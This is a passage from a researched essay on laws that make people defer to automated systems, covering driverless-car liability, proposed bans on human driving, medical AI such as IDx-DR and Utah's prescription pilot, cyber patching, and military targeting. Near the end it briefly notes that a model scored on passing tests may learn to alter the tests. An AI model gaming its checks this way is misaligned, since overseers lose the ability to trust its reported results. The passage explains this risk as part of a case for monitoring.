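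That immunity covers only criminal law. For compensation, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible, which it is much better equipped to do than an injured pedestrian. Users cannot claim for their own injuries if the sole cause of the accident was their negligence in switching the system on at an unsuitable time.

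German law protects victims similarly through an older rule that makes a car's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody was at fault. The keeper must have insurance. In 2017 Germany let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system drives, and raised the limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries in such cases from €5 million to €10 million. The car must record when control passes between person and machine, which helps a court decide which was driving. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can shut them down remotely, and the keeper's insurance must also cover that supervisor.

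Germany and Britain differ more in what they expect of the person in the car. A German driver must take over when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. A driver who sees smoke coming from the bonnet shouldn't wait for a message, but one who has lawfully been reading email may have missed a problem that later seems obvious to a court. The British immunity gives drivers more certainty, because it generally lasts until the car has signalled them to take over and they have had time to respond.

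### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

No comparable statute covers doctors, but ordinary malpractice law could create a duty to defer without one. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, describes how this might happen in the United States. A doctor must show the skill of a reasonably competent colleague. Once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis, a doctor who didn't use it would fall below that standard. The change could come quickly, because a hospital can send scans to a remote computer instead of buying expensive equipment.

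A doctor who used the AI but rejected its diagnosis would then take "a terrible malpractice risk". Froomkin and colleagues see only one exception: a plainly absurd result, which a doctor would be negligent to follow. Recognising such a result takes training, but hospitals would need fewer diagnostic specialists and would train fewer.

Their greatest concern is that the AI could eventually stop improving. If it consistently mistook one disease for another and doctors always treated patients accordingly, the records would contain few cases in which anybody had tried the right treatment. The error would then be hard to find, whether by training a new version of the AI or through outside research. The three authors therefore want the legal standard to require a doctor's meaningful participation, although this would cost more. That requirement would keep doctors employed, but it wouldn't by itself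 make them willing to disagree with the AI. The authors accept that this needs further rules, which would have to balance the value of human judgment against the patient's interest in the best result.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that English law need not require doctors to follow AI just because it is more accurate on average. English courts generally accept a doctor's decision if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it and the reasoning is logical. In Berz's view, a duty to follow AI could arise only if regulators had approved the system, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, it suited the patient, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A doctor who departed from endorsed advice would have to explain why, but would not automatically be negligent.

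This would protect patients who differ from those on whom the AI performs well. The requirement that doctors understand the advice has weaker support. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, and citations made wrong answers more persuasive in the dermatology trial. Berz's argument about record-keeping is stronger. English courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep evidence it had a duty to preserve, so a hospital that deletes an AI's outputs could lose on that basis. Hospitals would therefore have a reason to keep the records that show which overrides were sensible.

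Juries decide most American malpractice trials, so their reactions may matter as much as legal doctrine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. If the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their view of the doctor.

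In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

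That information matters because courts see only the disagreements that ended badly. Berz gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. Among 10,000 women, it would flag 90 with cancer and 891 without. A radiologist who dismissed a flag with no other information would be right about 91% of the time, but only the women with cancer would have reason to sue. Dismissing every flag would still be foolish, because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering another test. But a jury that knew these figures could judge a single dismissal more fairly.

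These experiments measured people's reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of how often they would lose lawsuits.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) describes cases in which people hold a human operator responsible for the failure of a system over which the operator had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued that operators can instead protect the reputations of the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. Her examples included the accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447.

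The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her argument fairly well. An Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety operator, who had been looking at a phone instead of the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator deserved some of the blame, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, which is a task people do badly.

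The Überlingen judgments fit this pattern much less well. The Swiss court convicted managers and a project leader but not the controller's colleague at the workstations, and the Spanish courts cleared the crew whom accident investigators had criticised. The controller on duty could not defend himself at any of these trials because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in February 2004, years before the courts established how far the company had failed the controller. The French appeal court in the Air France 447 case also held the companies responsible.

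Blame seems to fall most easily on the operator before anyone has examined the system's design, the training and the staffing. Major air accidents get that examination because governments pay for independent investigators and bereaved families can find specialist lawyers. A nurse who follows a faulty dosing program may get neither. The sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over errors in its Horizon software waited up to two decades for a court to examine the software properly.

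Deference rules could reduce this unfairness if they also protected the people who obeyed them. A train driver who cannot release the brakes is hard to blame for a needless stop. The risk of blame is greater under a rule that tells people to obey unless the machine is obviously wrong, because a court will already know the result when it decides what was obvious.

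## Whether people should be barred from driving

Several philosophers and lawyers think governments should eventually ban human driving on public roads to save lives. A ban would also reduce court disputes about who was in control of a car. It would go much further than the deference rules now in force because it would put the machine in control of every journey, whereas a train's braking computer takes over only when it detects danger.

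### The "drunk robot" argument

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argued for a ban in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017). Their argument has four steps:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who haven't agreed to them.
2. The public tolerates the risks of driving only because they seem necessary for transport and convenience. It supports laws against drunk driving because nobody needs to be drunk to travel.
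3. Once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary risk.
4. That person is then the moral equivalent of a "drunk robot", and the law should forbid human driving as it forbids drunk driving.

To justify a ban on human driving, self-driving cars need only be safer for other people than human drivers are. By Waymo's count, its taxis already have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. But Sparrow and Howard have in mind a car that can drive unsupervised both in cities and on sealed country roads, and Waymo's record comes mostly from cities.

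The comparison with drunk driving depends on whether we look at the ratio of the risks or the number of added injuries. Suppose that over a million miles a machine injures 1 person, a sober driver injures 5 and a drunk driver injures 20. Driving sober instead of using the machine multiplies the risk by five, while driving drunk instead of sober multiplies it by four. But the first choice adds 4 injuries and the second adds 15. This is a good reason to punish drunk driving more severely, but it doesn't necessarily justify allowing sober driving, since the law also forbids much smaller risks, such as driving with a broken brake light.

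A more serious problem is timing. Sparrow and Howard say that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once they are. Taken literally, this leaves no period in which both are acceptable, yet Waymo needed years on roads shared with human drivers to show how safe its cars were. In practice, Sparrow and Howard accept with regret that people and driverless cars will share the roads for a long time.

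Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, state the conditions more carefully. Driverless cars must be as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, be as good at getting people where they want to go, and impose less risk on others. A person may refuse the safer option if the extra cost to them is more than modest, so someone who can't afford to replace their ordinary car does nothing wrong by driving it.

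Their standard for risk is much stricter. They would count even a 5% or 10% increase in the risk of death or serious injury to others as significant. By that standard, a couple travelling together would normally be obliged to let the safer driver drive, which few people would accept.

### How much safer the machines would have to be

In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) argue that people accept risks like those of traffic only if they get something in return. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to reject another explanation, that the risks are too small to matter. On this view, people put up with other drivers because everyone benefits from being able to travel. If driverless cars provided the same benefit, people would get nothing in return for the extra danger from those who insisted on driving.

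Müller and Gogoll would therefore ban manually driven cars from regular traffic once driverless cars are significantly safer. They also propose accommodating the many people who like driving. The ban could still allow driving on private roads and racetracks, which Bhargava and Berkey would also permit. People could also steer cars on ordinary roads while a computer blocks dangerous manoeuvres, which would preserve some of the pleasure of driving.

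In Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016), the law professor Michael Dorf asked what safety ratio would justify a ban: ten times safer than human drivers, a hundred times or a thousand? Crashes had killed almost 40,000 Americans the year before. If everyone switched to driverless cars:

lives saved per year = 40,000 × (1 − 1 ÷ safety ratio)

If human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, automated cars that were ten times safer would save 36,000 lives, a hundred times safer 39,600, and a thousand times safer 39,960. Anyone who opposes a ban on human driving when the cars are ten times safer therefore has little reason to support one when they are a thousand times safer.

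The benefit of a ban depends much more on how many people are still driving. If 95% of travel had already switched voluntarily to automated cars that were ten times safer, banning the remaining human driving would save about 1,800 lives a year, assuming the remaining drivers were average. A ban that late would inconvenience few people, but it would also save far fewer lives than an earlier one.

Bhargava and Berkey expect a larger benefit from replacing the last human drivers. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. The gain per car grows because driverless cars can coordinate with each other, so they compare refusing to switch with refusing a vaccine, which also leaves other people less protected. But Waymo's cars have achieved their large reduction in injuries while surrounded almost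 entirely by human drivers, so much of the benefit seems to be available without near-universal adoption.

### Objections to any ban

Some objections to barring people from driving would remain even if driverless cars were safe, cheap and available everywhere. Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill hold that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and many of them take "harm" to mean a violation of rights. Imposing a small risk on others doesn't violate their rights. If it did, jogging on the pavement would be wrong, because the runner might knock someone over.

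Suppose driverless cars are available, and one person drives to work by hand while another goes for a drive just for fun. The second person adds more unnecessary risk, because they could have stayed at home and imposed almost none. If driving for fun violates nobody's rights, as most people believe, neither does driving to work by hand. Bhargava and Berkey avoid this conclusion by holding that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already. The two sides therefore also disagree about whether people act wrongly when they drive for pleasure today.

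People reach different answers depending on whether they consider one trip or many. At the current American death rate, a 10-mile drive carries about a one in 8 million chance of a death, whether the driver's or someone else's. Over 500,000 miles, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chance is about one in 170. The risk from one trip seems too small to justify forbidding it, but a driving licence allows thousands of trips.

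#### The value of driving

Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tried to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement but failed, since a passenger can move just as freely. He thought the right could be better defended by its consequences. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, favour a gradual ban but urge regulators to consider what would be lost. Driving is one of the most widely shared human experiences, and it makes all kinds of people deal with each other on roughly equal terms.

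Jordan, in *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, objects that driving is a skill that takes judgment, and that barring people from it would deprive them of something valuable. Bhargava and Berkey reply that the loss of pleasure is modest, and that nobody accepts the pleasure of drinking as an excuse for drunk driving. This is a good answer for people who drive for fun, since they could use a racetrack, but it is less satisfying for someone who values being able to go anywhere without relying on a company's software.

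A ban would also limit people's freedom to choose which risks to take. Some opponents of compulsory vaccination say the state shouldn't make people accept one risk to avoid another. Bhargava and Berkey answer that a driverless car only reduces the risks people already face on the road. That isn't quite true, because a careful driver could die in a crash caused by a software fault that would never have affected their own driving. Sparrow and Howard accept that a machine could beat the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers, but they expect machines to improve fast enough that this won't matter for long.

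Automation can also increase people's freedom, as Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) note in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*. A blind person who can summon a driverless car gains a great deal of freedom, but making such cars available doesn't require barring anyone else from driving.

#### Surveillance and control

A driverless taxi company knows where its passengers go, and its cars film the streets. Phones and number-plate cameras already track many drivers. National Review also raised the worry that a car might refuse to take somebody to a place the authorities disapproved of. A legislature could limit how long companies keep travel records and forbid them to refuse lawful destinations. Somebody who distrusts these protections can now drive an old car and leave the phone at home. A ban would remove that option, so the protections would have to be much more reliable.

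#### Dependence on a few companies

If only a few companies ran the cars, people would also depend on those companies' prices and business decisions. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024. That was a minor inconvenience when people could drive themselves, but under a ban, a similar withdrawal could leave a town with little transport. Regulators could require companies to give notice before leaving, or could pay another company to take over, as they do with some bus routes.

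A fault or attack could stop many cars at once. In 2015, two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Companies can reduce this danger by using different software from one another and by designing cars that work without a network connection. However, cars that rely on coordination would lose some of their advantage when disconnected.

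Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, thinks people exaggerate such failures. His example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when stalled Waymo cars made the news. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers. This comparison is a good argument for allowing driverless cars but a weaker one for banning human drivers, who kept moving that night by going around the stalled Waymos. Under a ban, every car could have been waiting for the same overloaded staff.

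### Objections to an early ban

Cost is an objection to an early ban on driving, though this objection could eventually disappear. If driverless cars are expensive, a ban would stop poorer people from getting to work while richer people bought new cars. Bhargava and Berkey reject an immediate ban even once new driverless cars cost no more than ordinary ones, because most people could not afford to replace their cars straight away.

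A ban on driving could strand people in the countryside if taxi companies found it unprofitable to serve them. O'Malley (2026), in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, expects rural service to improve instead, because the driver's pay is the largest cost of running a bus or taxi. Without drivers, a village with a few buses a day might get several an hour. That is plausible, but a government could wait until the better service was running before taking away people's cars.

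Taxi and delivery drivers could lose their jobs to driverless vehicles even without a ban on driving, as long as customers prefer the cheaper service. Job losses are therefore mainly a reason to manage how quickly companies introduce these vehicles. A ban would make the losses more sudden and would also take work from drivers whose customers still wanted a human.

The other reason to wait is the lack of evidence. Sparrow and Howard admit that it would be difficult to establish what roads with only driverless cars would be like, and after a ban, few practised drivers would be left if they were needed again.

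### Rules short of a general ban

A government could bar only the most dangerous drivers from driving. In the earlier example, 10 dangerous drivers in 100 raised the average from 2 crashes per million miles to 3.8. If driverless cars averaged 1, requiring everyone to use them would reduce the overall average to 1, while requiring only those 10 drivers to use them would reduce it to 1.9. The narrower rule would achieve about two-thirds of the benefit and let the other 90 people keep driving. However, courts usually identify dangerous drivers only after they have offended. Some American states already impose speed limiters on such drivers, and requiring them to use driverless cars would be a similar penalty.

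Higher insurance premiums could discourage people from driving without forbidding it. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to be cheaper to insure and hire. They also expect injured people to sue drivers who drove when a safer system was available, which would raise premiums further. But many American states require only about $25,000 of cover for one person's injuries, while federal transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million. Premiums based on such low cover would be far too small to reflect the risk to others. Raising the minimum would bring premiums closer to that risk, but then mainly richer people could afford to drive.

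Sparrow and Howard think governments are most likely to require all new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls. Bhargava and Berkey support ending the sale of new manual cars for public roads once their conditions are met. Until then, they suggest tax credits for driverless cars, taxes on manual ones and buyback programmes. If owners scrapped 6% of the remaining manual cars each year after sales ended, half would still be on the road after 11 years and 29% after 20. Ending sales this way would give people time to adjust, but some might keep their old cars longer because they could not buy new manual ones.

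Sparrow and Howard's alternative is to forbid people from manually driving self-driving cars on public roads. This could discourage people who love driving from buying such a car, so they might keep an older car without automatic braking.

Automated-only zones, such as a city centre or a motorway lane, would restrict fewer journeys than a national ban. They would also show whether driverless cars become much safer when no human drivers are nearby. If the cars failed, officials could reopen the zone to drivers who still had cars and experience. Zones are therefore a better first step, provided that people without access to a driverless car have another way through.

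### The position in 2026

No country or American state appears to have enacted or formally proposed a general ban on human driving. The United States has instead proposed making it easier to build cars without controls for a human driver. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the current federal brake standard requires a foot pedal and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In June, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced a proposal to drop these requirements for vehicles that people will never drive. Those vehicles would still have to meet the current limits on stopping distance.

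Under NHTSA's proposed changes to federal brake standards, cars with manual controls would keep their pedals, so ordinary drivers would lose no control. The existing requirements apply until the agency adopts a final rule. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) pointed out that the agency had not yet proposed a standard for how well automated systems must drive. Compelling everyone to use driverless cars would be hard to justify before such a standard exists.

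Political resistance has mostly been to allowing driverless cars, not to making them compulsory. Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) criticised American politicians who oppose them despite Waymo's safety record. In Britain, the GMB union called in September for driverless cars to be introduced more slowly to protect taxi and private hire drivers. O'Malley also cites reports that the team of Andy Burnham, now prime minister, was more sceptical of driverless cars than the previous government.

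Slotkin argues that the public is reluctant partly because nearly all drivers think they are better than average, and so compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. That would make a ban on human driving even harder to pass than a law permitting automated cars, because each driver could believe the ban was meant for somebody else. UnHerd (2019) compared the likely reaction with Americans' defence of their right to own guns. In The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, a campaign group, the Human Driving Association, has already called for a constitutional right to drive.

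An ethics commission appointed by the German government also expressed doubts in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). It accepted that introducing automated cars might be a moral duty if they reduced harm, but considered a legal duty to use them ethically questionable if it made people submit to the demands of technology. Its chairman, the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, later said that people should be able to decide whether to give up control of the car, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020).

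## Deference to AI in medicine, cyber defence, war and general decisions

A ban on human driving would at least concern a single task, with a long record of crashes to measure machines against. Doctors, network engineers, military officers and civil servants now use AI for work that is often harder to define and to check. Whether a law could reasonably make them defer to it depends on how many of the features behind earlier deference rules are present:

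- a narrow task, as when a reactor's protection system compares pressure with a set limit;
- a measurable outcome, as when a train stops before the signal or fails to;
- a stable version, so that people use the same system that engineers tested;
- independent checks, such as the paper ballots behind a machine count;
- a safe fallback, such as climbing away from a runway hidden in fog;
- too little time for a person to decide, as in the last seconds before a mid-air collision.

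A rule can be justified without one of these conditions only if something else makes up for it. Vote counting isn't urgent, for example, but requiring machines is still reasonable because there are paper ballots.

### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage is not treated in time. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether it finds more than mild disease. If it does, the patient should see an eye specialist.

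*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. To succeed, the system had to exceed a minimum for each measure by more than chance could explain, which meant the lower end of each confidence interval had to be above the minimum.

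| | Minimum | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, and the researchers could fully analyse results for 819. The results show that sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%, because the lower bound of the confidence interval was 81.8%. The trial did not compare the system with doctors. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, so the 75% minimum was at least as demanding as matching those specialists.

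An outside company locked the software before the trial and blocked the manufacturer's access to it until the trial ended. Experts who could not see the software's results graded a separate, more detailed set of photographs. These precautions mattered because an almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics.

The system also has a good fallback. It gives no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor, which happened with 4% of patients, and a false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist rather than to treatment. Misses are more serious. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, although it caught 37 of the 38 whose sight was in most danger. It also tests for only one disease. Six people it cleared had a feature that can indicate glaucoma, and about two of them may have had glaucoma.

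The FDA's decision permits clinics to rely on IDx-DR but does not require them to. A legislature could reasonably go further by requiring clinics to refer everyone the system flags, while leaving doctors free to refer anyone else. In the trial, this requirement would have sent 238 people to a specialist, 173 of whom had the disease. The proportion with the disease would be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers recruited some high-risk patients. Forbidding doctors to refer patients the system had cleared would save some appointments, but it would also prevent them from referring any of the 25 people with the disease whom the system missed.

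Such a rule would have to name the product, because IDx-DR's results do not show whether different software works. AEYE Health's rival system therefore needed its own trials, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three, with more than 1,200 patients.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a task for which there is less evidence. Since January 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State law allows only licensed people to prescribe, but a 2024 statute lets officials waive such rules for AI trials. The chatbot asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

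The contract reduces human review in three phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it has reached the pharmacy, and from then on they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, pharmacists can send a renewal back to one, and the state can end the trial at any time.

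The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the trial only after it had begun, called in April for its immediate suspension. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who skip this may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Doctronic argued in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The board was comparing Doctronic's system with a careful doctor, while Doctronic was comparing it with a busy one. The state refused to suspend the trial, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

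TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before accepting the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want to know more about 65 of them. Most of those 65 might be harmless, but doctors who checked only 5–10% of renewals would see between three and seven of them. The 91% figure may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because the doctors judged each case from information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, it and the doctors could make the same mistake. The doctors also worked for Doctronic,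 and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes. The state has started an independent review.

Doctronic's contract lists what to measure but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with another company, Legion, whose AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That is an improvement, but 1,250 requests are too few to rule out rare, serious errors. By the calculation used earlier for road deaths (3 ÷ n), a system that made none in 1,250 requests could still make one in about every 400 requests.

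An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. It had no firm evidence of benefits yet. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every order by July, but that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three more trials in October, including one for first prescriptions for acne.

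Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Under Doctronic's contract, the software is expected to keep changing as clinical results feed back into its training. Utah's results therefore cover a changing product, unlike those from IDx-DR's trial, which tested one fixed version. A patient who needs a renewal usually has days to spare, so there is also little reason to turn this permission into a duty.

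### Automatic patching and blocking

Cyber defenders have much less time. When a software company publishes a patch to fix a security flaw, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI can speed up that work. In November 2026, the British government said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were continuing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

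People have often been too slow. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used that May, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The usual reason for waiting is to test whether a patch will break something. Suppose that testing would catch any bad patch. It is still better to install at once if:

chance of attack per day × days spent testing × cost of an attack > chance that the patch is bad × cost of the outage

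If a hospital tests a security patch for seven days before installing it, and each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of an attack costing £10 million, waiting costs £70,000 on average. If 1% of patches cause a £500,000 outage, installing the patch immediately costs £5,000 on average. Faster attacks raise the daily chance of an attack and strengthen the case for automatic patching.

That calculation treats each hospital separately. If a law made all of them install the same bad patch within the same hour, none could send patients to its neighbours. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the main program but not this type of update, so in practice they had already given up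 their override. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers, it might have crashed only about 85,000.

Automatic blocking, which cuts off a connection or computer that looks suspicious, has a different weakness. Suppose a system examines 10 million connections a day, 100 of them hostile. It catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks only 0.01% of the rest, but that is still about 1,000 harmless connections, so about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes. Mistakenly blocking an office laptop is a nuisance, but blocking a water plant's controls could do more harm than the attack. An attacker who knows the rule may also imitate hostile traffic from a legitimate address, so that the defender cuts off its own customers. Designers of automatic train brakes, by contrast, have not had to treat deliberate attempts to trigger the brakes as the normal case.

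Existing laws mostly stop short of requiring deference. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, requires suitable products to install security updates automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them. Since 2021, American federal agencies have had to fix listed security flaws by set deadlines, but their staff decide how. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen security rules for essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

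A stricter rule would be reasonable for ordinary office computers, as long as suppliers release each patch in stages and can reverse it. Hospitals and power stations need an exemption for equipment that cannot safely restart, but they should have to isolate that equipment from the internet in the meantime.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

Armed forces also gain from acting faster, but a mistaken strike cannot be reversed like a bad patch. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. The current system, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February.

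That is one target every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had checked targets around the clock, they could have spent 29 minutes on each. But the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent checking, because planners can prepare a list of buildings months ahead. Preparing early is also risky, because a building may have changed use by the time the missile arrives.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know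 what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir and its critics could both be partly right, because software can process an outdated record correctly and still direct a missile at a school. If that happened in Minab, a more accurate algorithm would not have helped, but a person with a recent photograph might have. A legal duty to follow the system's recommendation would have removed that person's authority to object.

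It would also conflict with the laws of war. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. The legal fallback is therefore to hold fire, and attackers usually have time to wait when the target is a fixed building.

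People have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so the argument for automatic defence is much stronger. But these systems can still misidentify aircraft. In 2003, American Patriot missile-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet in Iraq, killing three airmen.

A one-way rule could use the machine's speed to prevent strikes instead. If the software found a school or hospital near a proposed target, it could block the strike until a senior officer had verified the target from recent images. Verification would take time, and an enemy might exploit the rule by placing weapons beside schools. The rule would also fail if the list of schools was as old as the rest of the intelligence.

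### What a rule about general-purpose models could specify

A deference rule has to state who must defer, to which output and on what question. Aviation regulators could write such a rule for collision alarms because the alarms have only a few possible commands. A general-purpose model can produce answers on subjects as different as tax and chest pain, and its output may change if someone rewords the question. A law telling officials to follow its advice would give undefined power to the model and the company that trains it.

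Legislators could instead name one decision, such as whether a photograph shows diabetic eye disease. They would need to specify the version of the model, the wording of the question, the information that staff supply and the minimum accuracy. The law would then treat the model as a narrow tool, and the evidence for it could be as good as that for IDx-DR.

Keeping the system's version fixed is the hard part. The IDx-DR trial began recruiting in January 2017, and the FDA authorised the system 15 months later. Developers of general-purpose models may release several new versions in that time. A regulator could freeze an old version and give up the improvements, or rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update. Rerunning the tests is quick, but the cases may be in a newer model's training data, and good results on them may not carry over to unusual patients.

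### Errors that are not random

A collision alarm follows rules that engineers wrote, but a general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of data. Its developers then reinforce the outputs that score well, so it may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. For example, a model scored on whether a program passes its tests may learn to alter the tests. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, therefore calls for monitoring that detects unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as well as mistakes.

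This changes the arithmetic of deference. Earlier calculations multiplied an error rate by an average harm, which works if errors fall more or less at random:

expected harm = sum over all decisions of (chance of error × harm if wrong)

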